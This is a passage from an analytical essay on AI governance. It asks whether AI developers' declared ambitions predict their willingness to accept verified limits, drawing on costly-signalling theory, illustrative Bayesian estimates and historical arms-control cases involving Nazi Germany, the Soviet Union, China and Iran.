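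In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although being able to do so creates a greater risk of war. He acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave this way, and found this puzzling. His models are about threats, whereas someone who wants to reassure a rival must distinguish himself from untrustworthy actors who pretend to be trustworthy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that costly signals can reassure when trustworthy actors will take greater risks than untrustworthy ones to reach mutual cooperation.

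*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts signals by whether the actor incurs the cost now or later and whether the final cost depends on the actor keeping its word. This adds two types of cost to the previous two. *Instalment costs* fall due in the future whether or not the actor keeps its word. The actor incurs *reducible costs* immediately but can recover them by doing what it said it would. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Quek.

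| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Does keeping its word reduce the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Delaying a training run |
| Instalment | Later | No | Signing a long, irrevocable contract to fund outside safety research |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | Giving evaluators the right to publish any breach |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, by some or all of it | Paying a deposit that comes back if inspectors confirm compliance |

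Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments. Each made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs helped when it was low. Nobody has shown that this applies to AI companies, but if it does, a modest refundable deposit would reassure people more than a modest sacrifice.

A costly signal of one intention may reveal little about another. A developer that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres shows convincingly that it wants advanced AI. The spending is much weaker evidence of whether it would accept a limit if its rivals did, because a developer willing to make that bargain would also need data centres.

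### An illustrative estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Call a developer *willing* if it would accept a verified deal to limit its own development, and suppose that an observer begins by thinking the chance of this is 0.5. The developer then announces, "We will build superintelligence first." Of willing developers, 80 per cent would say this, because they too want money and staff, and so would 90 per cent of unwilling ones. The new estimate is the share of all such announcements that come from willing developers:

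(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 0.47.

The announcement is bad news about the developer's willingness, but it lowers the estimate by only three percentage points. If the developer instead admits outside inspectors, which 60 per cent of willing developers and 10 per cent of unwilling ones would do, the estimate rises to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. Silence and refusal are evidence too:

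| What the observer learns | Willing developers who would do this | Unwilling developers who would do this | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says it will build superintelligence first | 80% | 90% | 0.47 |
| It does not say so | 20% | 10% | 0.67 |
| It admits outside inspectors | 60% | 10% | 0.86 |
| It refuses them | 40% | 90% | 0.31 |

The announcement's *predictive value*, meaning how much it should change the observer's estimate, depends on the ratio between the two percentages, not on how shocking the words are. If a developer both makes the announcement and admits inspectors, and the two acts are independent among developers of the same kind, the estimate is about 0.84, so the announcement hardly reduces the reassurance that the inspectors provide.

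Someone who thinks that ambitious goals predict refusal would dispute the first percentage. If only 40 per cent of willing developers would make the announcement, making it would lower the estimate to 0.31, as much as refusing inspectors does. The objection is reasonable, and only evidence about real developers could settle it. The evidence from inspections can be challenged in a similar way. If a company could choose what inspectors saw, perhaps half of unwilling developers would agree to the visit, and agreeing would raise the estimate only to 0.55.

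The observer could learn more from an explicit statement about agreements than from the boast. Suppose that 40 per cent of unwilling developers would say "We will sign no limit on our development, whatever our rivals do", and 10 per cent of willing ones would say it to improve their bargaining position. The estimated probability that a developer who says this is willing would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. A developer could still say it falsely without penalty, but the statement is about the agreement that the observer wants to predict.

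### How much trust an agreement needs

A rival can't decide what to do from an estimate of 0.47 or 0.86 alone. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd defined trust as one actor's belief that another would rather return cooperation than exploit it. How much trust an actor needs to cooperate depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

A simplified version of his reasoning takes continued racing as worth 0. Let *R* be the gain from mutual cooperation, *T* the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and *S* the loss from being exploited. The other side is trustworthy with probability *p*, in which case it cooperates, and otherwise it cheats. Cooperating is then worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*S*. Cheating is worth *pT*, because there is nothing to gain from cheating a cheat. Cooperation is the better choice when

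*p* > *S* / (*S* + *R* − *T*).

If *R* is 4, *T* is 2 and *S* is 6, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. A rival should agree to cooperate if its estimate is 0.86 and refuse if it is 0.47. But it would also have refused at 0.5, its estimate before any announcement, so the boast has not changed its decision.

Suppose that inspectors would detect cheating early enough to cut the loss from being exploited from 6 to 1. The threshold falls to 1/3, so the rival should cooperate at either estimate, even if it thinks the other developer is slightly more likely than not to be untrustworthy. Verification is therefore useful even if it doesn't change how trustworthy the developers think each other are.

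With *R* and *T* fixed, the boast would change the decision only if *S* were between about 1.8 and 2. Admitting inspectors would change it for any *S* between 2 and 12, even if they did not reduce *S*. Both ranges depend on the invented percentages, but they show how rarely a weak signal should determine what a rival does.

The formula also requires *R* to be greater than *T*. If *T* is as large as *R*, the threshold is at least 1 and no amount of trust is enough, because the actor would do at least as well by cheating a rival it knew to be honest. As long as *R* is above 0, such an actor is not unconditionally hostile but is in the same position as Fearon's gunslingers. Early detection might lower *T* as well as *S*, and then the same actor would have a reason to keep its word. "Would accept a verified deal" and "is trustworthy" therefore mean slightly different things, and an observer who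 applies the estimates to this threshold has to assume that they describe the same actors.

Another, more serious simplification is the assumption that a trustworthy rival always cooperates. A trustworthy rival may cheat because it fears being cheated, which Yoder and Haynes and other scholars call the security dilemma. If a trustworthy rival would cooperate only some of the time, an actor has to multiply that chance by its estimate that the rival is trustworthy. With an estimate of 0.86 and a threshold of 0.75, a trustworthy rival would have to cooperate at least 87.5 per cent of the time. A developer therefore needs to convince its rival both that it would keep an agreement and that it expects the rival to keep it too.

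### Small steps

If neither side trusts the other enough for a large agreement, they can start with something smaller. The psychologist Charles Osgood described how in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), a book about the nuclear arms race. One side announces that it will take a limited conciliatory step by a certain date and invites the other to reciprocate, without making this a condition. It then takes the step on schedule, in a form the other side can check. It keeps enough strength throughout to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side has lost little and can stop.

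Two AI companies might begin by exchanging their methods for testing dangerous capabilities, then each let inspectors examine one model, and later each delay one training run. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, modelled such sequences formally and found that small cooperative gestures at the start can overcome mistrust among several parties as well as between two. This is encouraging for the AI industry, which has more than two leading developers.

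Dividing an agreement into stages can lower the trust needed to begin, because a successful first stage makes the later ones possible. If the earlier agreement is divided into ten equal stages, *R* is 0.4, *T* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.6 in each. A single stage on its own would still require a trust of 0.75, because dividing every payoff by ten doesn't change the threshold. But suppose an untrustworthy rival would cheat at once, and cheating by either side ends the arrangement. An actor that cooperates in the first stage then risks losing 0.6 for a chance to gain 4 in total, so the threshold for beginning falls to about 0.14.

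A cunning rival would reciprocate the early steps and wait to cheat until it had more to gain. With ten equal stages this would be tolerable, since the other side would gain 3.6 from nine successful stages and lose 0.6 from a betrayal in the last. But AI development may not divide so evenly. If most of the danger lies in the final step, when a rival could break away and build superintelligence in secret, a long record of small kept promises gives limited protection.

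The early steps must also be demanding enough to reveal something about the parties' intentions. If 95 per cent of willing developers and 90 per cent of unwilling ones would agree to a hotline, agreement raises the estimated probability that a developer is willing from 0.5 to only 0.51. An informative step is one that an untrustworthy rival would rather not take, which tends to make it riskier for an honest one too. Osgood's procedure works best where there is a step small enough that a developer could survive a betrayal but large enough that a cheat would avoid it.

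### How officials have read their rivals

According to the models, observers should discount cheap talk and attend to costly acts. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) asked whether officials do this. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews with former officials, to study three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's assessments of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, and the second Reagan administration's assessments of the Soviet Union as the Cold War ended.

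She compared three theses. According to the *capabilities thesis*, observers infer a rival's intentions from its armaments. According to the *behaviour thesis*, they look at costly actions, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing an arms treaty. According to her own *selective attention thesis*, leaders notice whatever fits their existing beliefs or makes a vivid personal impression, while intelligence organisations rely on what they are best at measuring. For each case she checked whether assessments changed as each thesis predicted, and what reasons the officials gave at the time.

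The selective attention thesis did best. In September 1938, after meeting Hitler, Neville Chamberlain described him in a letter as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Ronald Reagan repeatedly cited his impressions of Mikhail Gorbachev, whom he met at four summits, as a reason to believe that the Soviet leader sincerely wanted better relations. Both men gave great weight to private conversation, where insincere assurances are about as easy to give as sincere ones.

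Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, also relied partly on cheap talk, but it led him to the opposite conclusion from Chamberlain's. By 1934 Hitler's writings and speeches, along with Germany's actions, had convinced him that Germany meant to overturn the order in eastern Europe. He urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". This is a good argument for taking declared aims seriously and for asking who the audience was. Hitler had an obvious reason to reassure a British prime minister in private, but that reason did not apply to what he told Germans in public.

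Costly actions did change some leaders' views. Jimmy Carter said that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything before it. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to the scale of the invasion and partly to Carter's feeling that Leonid Brezhnev had betrayed the understanding they reached in Vienna six months earlier. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an aberration and still regarded the Soviet Union as merely opportunistic.

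By the middle of 1988, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had revised their view of Moscow, after Gorbachev accepted unequal missile cuts and began to withdraw from Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, who had been Reagan's defence secretary, thought neither act showed that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. His later statements suggest that he considered Gorbachev's commitment to communism the best guide to Gorbachev's intentions, and in 2002 he was still calling him a committed communist. Weinberger gave Gorbachev's declared ideology more weight than the agreements Gorbachev had made, which resembles the inference people now draw about AI developers.

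Yarhi-Milo found that neither Vance nor Weinberger updated his beliefs in office, but this does not necessarily mean that either was irrational. An observer who thinks a hostile government would have signed the same treaty has no reason to change his beliefs when it is signed. People who agree about the evidence can also reach different conclusions because they began with different beliefs. In the illustrative example, someone who began with an estimate of 0.1 would raise it only to 0.4 after seeing the inspectors admitted. He would still refuse an agreement that required 0.75, while his colleague who began at 0.5 would accept. However, Yarhi-Milo argues that some officials do not revise their beliefs at all even when the evidence is valuable, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

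In both Cold War cases, American intelligence services inferred Soviet intentions mainly from the size and quality of Soviet forces, and the British Chiefs of Staff judged German intentions from rearmament in much the same way. The American services did not revise their estimates of Soviet objectives until the middle of 1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had revised theirs. Their method was sometimes circular, since analysts projected Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred Soviet intentions from the projections. People who count an AI developer's chips and data centres could make the same mistake if they assume that it is racing, forecast its computing power on that assumption, and treat the forecast as proof that it is racing.

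Yarhi-Milo did not systematically test the role of ideology, and the observers she studied were all officials of Western democracies judging non-democratic governments. She also did not test whether they judged those governments' intentions correctly. She notes that to do so, she would first have had to establish what the Nazi and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be.

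## Governments with revolutionary aims: what they said and what they signed

Historians can compare what a revolutionary government declared with what it did over the following decades, which nobody can yet do for an AI developer. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, Communist China and the Islamic Republic of Iran all said they aimed to remake the world or a large part of it, and all signed agreements with countries they denounced. They varied widely in how well they kept those agreements, and the Soviet Union kept one and broke another in the same year.

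### Nazi Germany

In *Mein Kampf* (1925–26), Hitler wrote that Germans needed more land and should take it in eastern Europe, chiefly from Russia and its neighbours. He hoped to have Britain and Italy as allies but warned against any alliance with the Soviet leaders, arguing that nobody should make a treaty with a partner who wants only to destroy him.

His naval agreement with Britain in June 1935 fitted this plan. Germany promised to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of the tonnage of Britain's, with a higher limit for submarines. This required little restraint, because the Treaty of Versailles had allowed Germany much less and German shipyards needed years to reach the new limit. When war broke out in 1939, the surface fleet was still well short of it. Germany did cheat on the size of individual ships (the battleship *Bismarck*, officially 35,000 tons, displaced more than 41,000). In January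 1939 Hitler approved a building programme that would eventually have exceeded the ratio, and in April he renounced both the agreement and his non-aggression pact with Poland in the same speech.

The Munich agreement of September 1938 lasted less than six months. Hitler had said that the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. Three weeks after Britain and France conceded it, he ordered his army to prepare to conquer the rest of the country, and German troops entered Prague in March 1939.

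In August 1939 Hitler signed a ten-year non-aggression pact with Stalin, the kind of partner he had warned against. A secret protocol divided eastern Europe between them. In November he told his commanders that Germany would keep the pact only as long as it served its purpose. Germany kept it for 22 months, while it fought in the west and imported Soviet grain and oil. Three months before he invaded the Soviet Union, Hitler described the coming war to his generals as a struggle "of ideologies and racial differences" (quoted in Mark Haas, *Ideologies and International Relations*, 2012), much as he had in *Mein Kampf*.

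Someone who took the book literally in 1933 would have expected the war of 1941 but not the pact that preceded it. Hitler's ideology predicted his aim but was little help in predicting his tactics, including which agreements he would sign and how long he would keep them. This is the strongest case for pessimists, because Hitler used agreements as manoeuvres, as Kissinger said a revolutionary power would. Better verification would probably have changed little. The other powers knew without inspectors that German tanks were in Prague, and their difficulty was deciding what to do about it.

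### The Soviet Union

According to Haas, prominent Soviet officials declared between the wars that peace could "only be guaranteed by the victorious proletarian revolution in all capitalist countries". Nikita Khrushchev spoke of peaceful coexistence from 1956, but his party still predicted in its 1961 programme that communism would triumph throughout the world. Kennan expected a government with these beliefs to sign documents for tactical reasons.

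Moscow and Washington agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders first used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In August 1963 the two governments signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban underground tests too, but these were harder to detect from a distance, and they could not agree on inspections. Moscow offered two or three a year and Washington wanted at least seven. Neither country tested in the atmosphere again, but both kept testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. The treaty therefore reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

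The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it had no inspections. A member that suspected a violation could at most complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed, then greatly expanded its germ-weapons programme under a civilian cover organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the extent of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

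The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also let each side station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories and visit bases at short notice. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States.

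Biopreparat was still working in 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, and for several years afterwards. So the change of leader since 1972, when Leonid Brezhnev was in charge, doesn't explain the contrast. The same government, with the same official ideology, was dismantling its missiles in front of American inspectors and making germ weapons at sites nobody could inspect, so its declared aims can't account for the difference.

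Inspections are the obvious explanation, but not the only one. Missiles are large and countable, while a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, so the INF Treaty was easier to verify and would have been harder to break even without inspections. Fear may also have contributed. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme too. If so, they were like Fearon's gunslingers, and inspections might have reassured them about the United States as well as deterring them from cheating.

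Monitoring did not prevent every violation. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then conceded in 1989 that it broke the treaty and agreed to tear it down. The Soviet Union cheated even though it knew the satellites were overhead, but the United States had time to object before the radar was finished, which it did not have with Biopreparat.

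The later history of the INF Treaty also suggests that ideology was not the main factor. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. If the accusation was correct, Russia, which had given up the goal of world revolution, broke a treaty that the Soviet Union had kept.

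Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the deep arms cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s came from a political system that was about to disappear, so it is difficult to say what it would have done without a treaty. Gorbachev may have wanted to get rid of the missiles anyway. That would weaken the INF Treaty as evidence that inspections can restrain a determined cheat, but the germ weapons show that he had not stopped all forms of cheating.

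An agreement to limit AI training would be harder to verify than one on missiles but easier than one on biological weapons. A large data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors would still have to establish what its owners are using it for.

### China

In 1957 Mao Zedong told an audience of communists in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. In July 1963 his government called the test ban "a big fraud" and demanded the complete destruction of nuclear weapons instead. China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. When other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, China denounced it as a plot by the two superpowers to keep their monopoly. An observer might reasonably have concluded that China would accept no limit on nuclear weapons.

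China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. It gave up little by joining, because countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. It did have to stop helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and its record on this was mixed. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold specialised magnets for uranium centrifuges to a laboratory in Pakistan that international inspectors did not monitor. After American protests, China promised in 1996 to give no more help to unmonitored facilities.

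A change in ideology may be only part of the explanation. Mao died in 1976, and by 1992 his successors were more interested in trade than in revolution. But Mao himself had begun to cooperate with the United States, the chief target of his revolutionary aims, twenty years earlier, when he wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. He did so without withdrawing those aims. In the joint communiqué that ended Richard Nixon's visit in 1972, the Chinese side declared that "the people want revolution", and both governments said that neither would seek to dominate the Asia-Pacific region.

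China could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and kept its bombs, so better terms can't explain why it waited until 1992. Ideology probably contributed to the delay. But France also refused to sign the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty five months after China. France had no revolutionary programme, but it was building its own arsenal and disliked arrangements that the United States and the Soviet Union had made without it. China had the same reasons, so Maoism alone probably doesn't explain its refusal.

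### Iran

The Islamic Republic of Iran has called the United States its chief enemy since 1979, and its officials have led crowds in chanting "Death to America". In July 2015 it nevertheless agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Four days later Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, said the deal would not change Iran's policy towards the "arrogant" American government.

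The restrictions were severe. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It shipped roughly 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium abroad and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms. It also agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations but well below the 90 per cent or so that a bomb usually requires. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor the whole supply chain and request access to places Iran had not declared.

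Iran had given the IAEA good reason for such intrusive rules. It had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 but had secretly built enrichment plants at Natanz, which an opposition group exposed in 2002, and Fordow, which Western governments revealed in 2009. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to designing a bomb until the end of 2003. The older rules had mostly confined inspectors to sites that Iran chose to declare.

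From January 2016 the IAEA reported every quarter that Iran was within the limits on enrichment and on its uranium stockpile. Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected this both times. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or regional allies. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. In July 2019 the inspectors confirmed that Iran had exceeded the stockpile limit and then the enrichment limit, as it had announced it would. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

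Iran also reduced the inspectors' access from February 2021. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its basic obligation to account for nuclear material, and the next day Israel attacked. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran had by then accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In late August Britain, France and Germany started a 30-day process for restoring United Nations sanctions, which came back into force in late September. In October Iran declared that the deal no longer bound it. In November the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile since the attacks.

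Iran's hostility to the United States was much the same in 2012, 2016 and 2021, but its nuclear conduct was very different. Sanctions explain more of the variation than hostility does. They had roughly halved Iran's oil exports by 2013, when Khamenei began to speak of "heroic flexibility" in negotiation. When sanctions returned, Iran lost most of the benefit of keeping the deal. Iran may have been only waiting for the restrictions to expire, having given up little it could not recover. The deal did not last long enough to tell. But a pessimist relying on Iran's declared aims would not have predicted three years of verified compliance, or that Washington would be the first to leave.

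### Ideology and settlement in civil wars

Four governments are arguably too few to support a general rule. There have been well over a hundred civil wars since 1945, and researchers have recorded what the parties said they wanted. Civil wars differ from contests between AI developers, especially because people are already killing each other, but they let us ask whether parties with sweeping aims are less likely to reach a settlement.

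Svensson (2007), in *Fighting with Faith*, examined every pair of a government and a rebel group that fought inside a country between 1989 and 2003, as listed in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard database of wars. He recorded each side's religious identity and whether either side made explicitly religious demands. When either did, the fighting was less likely to end in a negotiated settlement. This effect was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it could be large or small. Whether the two sides came from different religious traditions made no difference.

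This result gives some support to taking declared aims seriously, because the demands mattered, rather than the identities. Svensson argues that when people anchor a demand in their religion, they come to see the issue as indivisible, which makes the demand exclusive in the sense used earlier. The result also suggests that a statement about the matter under negotiation is more informative than a general fact about the speaker. However, Russell Leng and Patrick Regan found that identity matters too. In their comparison of more than 700 attempts at mediation between 1945 and 1995, religious differences between the parties made mediation harder, according to E-International Relations. The findings may differ because Leng and Regan counted attempts at mediation, while Svensson counted ways in which wars ended.

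Secular ideology could also obstruct a settlement by making each side doubt that the other can deliver what it has promised. Keels and Wiegand (2020), in *Mutually Assured Distrust*, argue that leaders use ideology to win supporters and may lose them by making concessions that violate it. This worsens the problem of trust in Fearon's account of war. They tested the argument statistically on the duration and outcome of all conflicts within states from 1975 to 2011. According to Basedau, Deitch and Zellman (2022), in *Rebels with a Cause*, Keels and Wiegand found that wars last longer as the sides' ideologies become less compatible.

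Basedau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from data on conflicts between 1946 and 2017. Secular ideologies were associated with longer wars during the Cold War, and religious ones have become more important since. They found little evidence that ideology makes wars more intense, and attribute intensity mainly to criminal activity by rebels.

A long war can still end in an agreement, however. Balcells and Kalyvas (2025), in *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, studied 178 civil wars between 1944 and 2016. In 41 of them the main rebel group was revolutionary socialist, meaning that it declared a Marxist programme at the start. At any given time these wars were ending at about 57 per cent of the rate of other wars. Once Balcells and Kalyvas allowed for foreign support, geography, wealth and other differences, the figure was about 67 per cent and less certain. But the wars ended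 in much the same ways:

| Outcome | Main rebels revolutionary socialist (40 wars) | Other main rebels (117 wars) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels won | 25% | 24% |
| Draw | 25% | 25% |
| Government won | 50% | 51% |

A draw may not be a negotiated settlement, so the table alone isn't enough to answer the question. *Did Marxism Make a Difference?*, a working paper on the same subject, even reported that wars with Marxist rebels were more likely than other wars to end in a negotiated compromise, though they were also longer and more lethal. The safest conclusion is that a revolutionary programme predicts a longer fight much better than it predicts how the fight will end.

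Some revolutionaries signed peace agreements once their circumstances changed. Balcells and Kalyvas cite work by Roger Fortuna on the 25 revolutionary socialist groups fighting in 1989, just before the Cold War ended. Eleven later reached a peace agreement, and four were still fighting in 2018. The loss of Soviet support presumably pushed some towards a settlement, but governments and mediators had also changed. Howard and Stark, in *How Civil Wars End*, show that negotiated settlements became more common in civil wars generally in the 1990s, and attribute this to a new international norm favouring negotiation.

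In 2016, Colombia's government ended its war with the FARC but not its war with the ELN. Both were Marxist groups that had fought the state since the 1960s and wanted a socialist revolution. Balcells and Kalyvas describe the ELN as more dogmatic than the FARC, so ideology may still have mattered, but the label "Marxist rebels" is too coarse to show how. The label "companies that want to build superintelligence" may be too coarse in the same way.

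Rebels may also adopt an ideology because it is useful. Walter (2017), in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars*, argues that an extreme ideology can help rebel leaders organise their movement, so moderate people might have reason to sound extreme. But Balcells and Kalyvas report that the Eritrean People's Liberation Front kept its ideology, goals and methods after it lost all Soviet and Cuban support. It lost that support because Moscow decided to back the new Ethiopian government after a Marxist coup there in 1974. The group's commitment to its ideology when it no longer brought it foreign support is better evidence of sincerity than a manifesto.

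### Whom leaders see as a threat

Ideology may affect agreements mainly through what leaders believe about each other. Haas has studied how ideology shaped relations between the great powers from the French Revolution to the end of the Cold War, and later in the Middle East. He argues that its effect depends on how far apart two governments' ideologies are. Leaders who are far apart assume the worst about each other's intentions. They believe conflict is eventually inevitable, so they regard any cooperation as temporary. They also fear that the rival's success will encourage its sympathisers in their own countries, perhaps to revolt.

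In the spring of 1939, Britain and France had strong reasons to ally with the Soviet Union against Germany, but Neville Chamberlain wrote privately in March of his "most profound distrust of Russia", and threatened to resign rather than sign an alliance. Around 1936, the French prime minister Léon Blum had complained that the fear of communism was neutralising the fear of Germany. Ideological distance thus helped keep the two democracies from making a deal that would have served them, while Hitler, who hated communism far more, made one with Stalin in August. A government's declared aims may reduce its rivals' willingness to negotiate more than its own.

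Haas says that ideological differences create powerful barriers to alliances, which take particularly strong incentives to overcome, and that they often delay alliances or break them up early. This fits the four governments fairly well. It explains why China might have stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty longer than its interests required, and why Hitler's pact with Stalin was so short. It fits relations between China and the Soviet Union less well. Both were communist, and Haas notes that the Soviet Union gave China massive aid in the 1950s, but by 1963 China was denouncing the Soviet Union for signing the test ban with the Americans.

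His evidence is largely what leaders said about their rivals, and leaders who had already decided on a policy could have used ideology to justify it. *The Ideological Peace* tested a related idea on the public. In four survey experiments in two countries, people found a foreign state less threatening when it shared their left-wing or right-wing views, and were less willing to support sanctions or force against it. Unlike historical cases, an experiment can separate ideology from other causes, but survey respondents have less at stake than a prime minister.

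Haas also found that factions within one country often see the same foreign government very differently, depending on how close their ideologies are to that government's. Iran agreed to its nuclear deal after electing Hassan Rouhani, a relative moderate, in 2013, although Khamenei had to approve the deal. So the people who might negotiate for a government may not all share its declared aim.

If Haas is right, large ambitions hinder cooperation less than incompatible views about who should hold power. Two American AI companies could both want superintelligence and still regard each other as fairly safe partners, while the American and Chinese governments might distrust each other even if neither wanted it.

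### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember Munich because it failed, while treaties that governments keep for decades get much less attention. Anyone who reasons from well-known cases will therefore probably overestimate how often ideologues cheat. The four governments in this section are also here because historians have documented them well and people argue about them, so they are a poor basis for estimating a rate of compliance.

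Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction. Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so they mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. In the 1990s a group of scholars argued that countries generally keep their regulatory treaties, with little need for punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted the record but disputed what it showed. They compared the scholars' reasoning to that of a school official who finds that orchestras which rehearse less play no more wrong notes at concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may simply have switched to easier music.

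They measured a treaty's difficulty by its *depth of cooperation*, the extent to which it requires a government to depart from what it would have done otherwise. Nobody can observe what the government would have done, so they estimated it from the situation when the parties signed or from the trend before that.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and without it only shallow ones survive. In a simple model that illustrates this, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them equally. Each would gain by cheating while the other kept its word, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

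Many arms agreements were shallow by this standard. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, of 1972, mostly froze the number of land-based missile launchers at levels the two superpowers had already planned. The second, of 1979, would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The Soviet Union more or less respected such limits, but this is weak evidence that it would have respected more demanding ones.

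Downs and colleagues suggest that selection distorts evidence from violations less than evidence from compliance. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they call the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, also had the most violations. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by about 20 per cent. Militarist Japan was the worst offender, but the United States, a liberal democracy, also cheated by building two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The US government failed to detect most of the Japanese violations and did little about those it knew of, so detection would not have been enough without some willingness to respond.

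Their argument limits what both optimists and pessimists about AI can infer from agreements. If a voluntary accord only requires developers to do what they already do, signing it doesn't show that they would accept a burdensome limit. Nor is every broken promise evidence about the promiser's ideology, because almost anyone is tempted to cheat on an agreement that demands large changes in behaviour and isn't enforced. A fair test would compare agreements that demand similar changes, with similar enforcement, between parties with different aims. The historical record doesn't allow such a clean comparison, so the table lists each government's declared aim, what the agreement required of it, and how others could check. The judgements about how much each agreement required are rough.

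| Government and declared aim | Agreement | Change it required | Outside checks | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany: land in eastern Europe | Naval agreement, 1935 | Little | None | Kept the overall limit but understated ships' sizes; renounced it in 1939 |
| | Munich, 1938 | Much: giving up further expansion | None needed | Broke it within six months |
| | Pact with Stalin, 1939 | Much, but only for a time | None needed | Kept it for 22 months, then invaded |
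| Soviet Union: worldwide victory of communism | Hotline, 1963 | Almost none | None needed | Kept it |
| | Test ban, 1963 | Moderate: moving tests underground | Detection from a distance | Kept it |
| | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Much | None | Broke it secretly for about two decades |
| | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Moderate | Satellites | Broke it with one radar, then gave the radar up |
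| | INF Treaty, 1987 | Much | Inspectors on site | Kept it |
| China: revolution against imperialism | Non-Proliferation Treaty, joined 1992 | Little at home, more on exports | Few for countries allowed the bomb | Kept its arsenal as allowed; disputed sales to Pakistan |
| Iran: resistance to the United States | Nuclear deal, 2015 | Much | Inspectors on site | Kept its main limits until a year after the United States left, then exceeded them openly |

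## How often AI companies kept their safety promises

AI companies made some of their public safety promises long enough ago that outsiders can now check them. Promises are a more direct test of the pessimistic inference than aims are, because a company can break a promise. The record is patchy, and much of it comes from what the companies chose to publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments of 2023

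In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary safety commitments requested by the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how far all 16 had kept their commitments.

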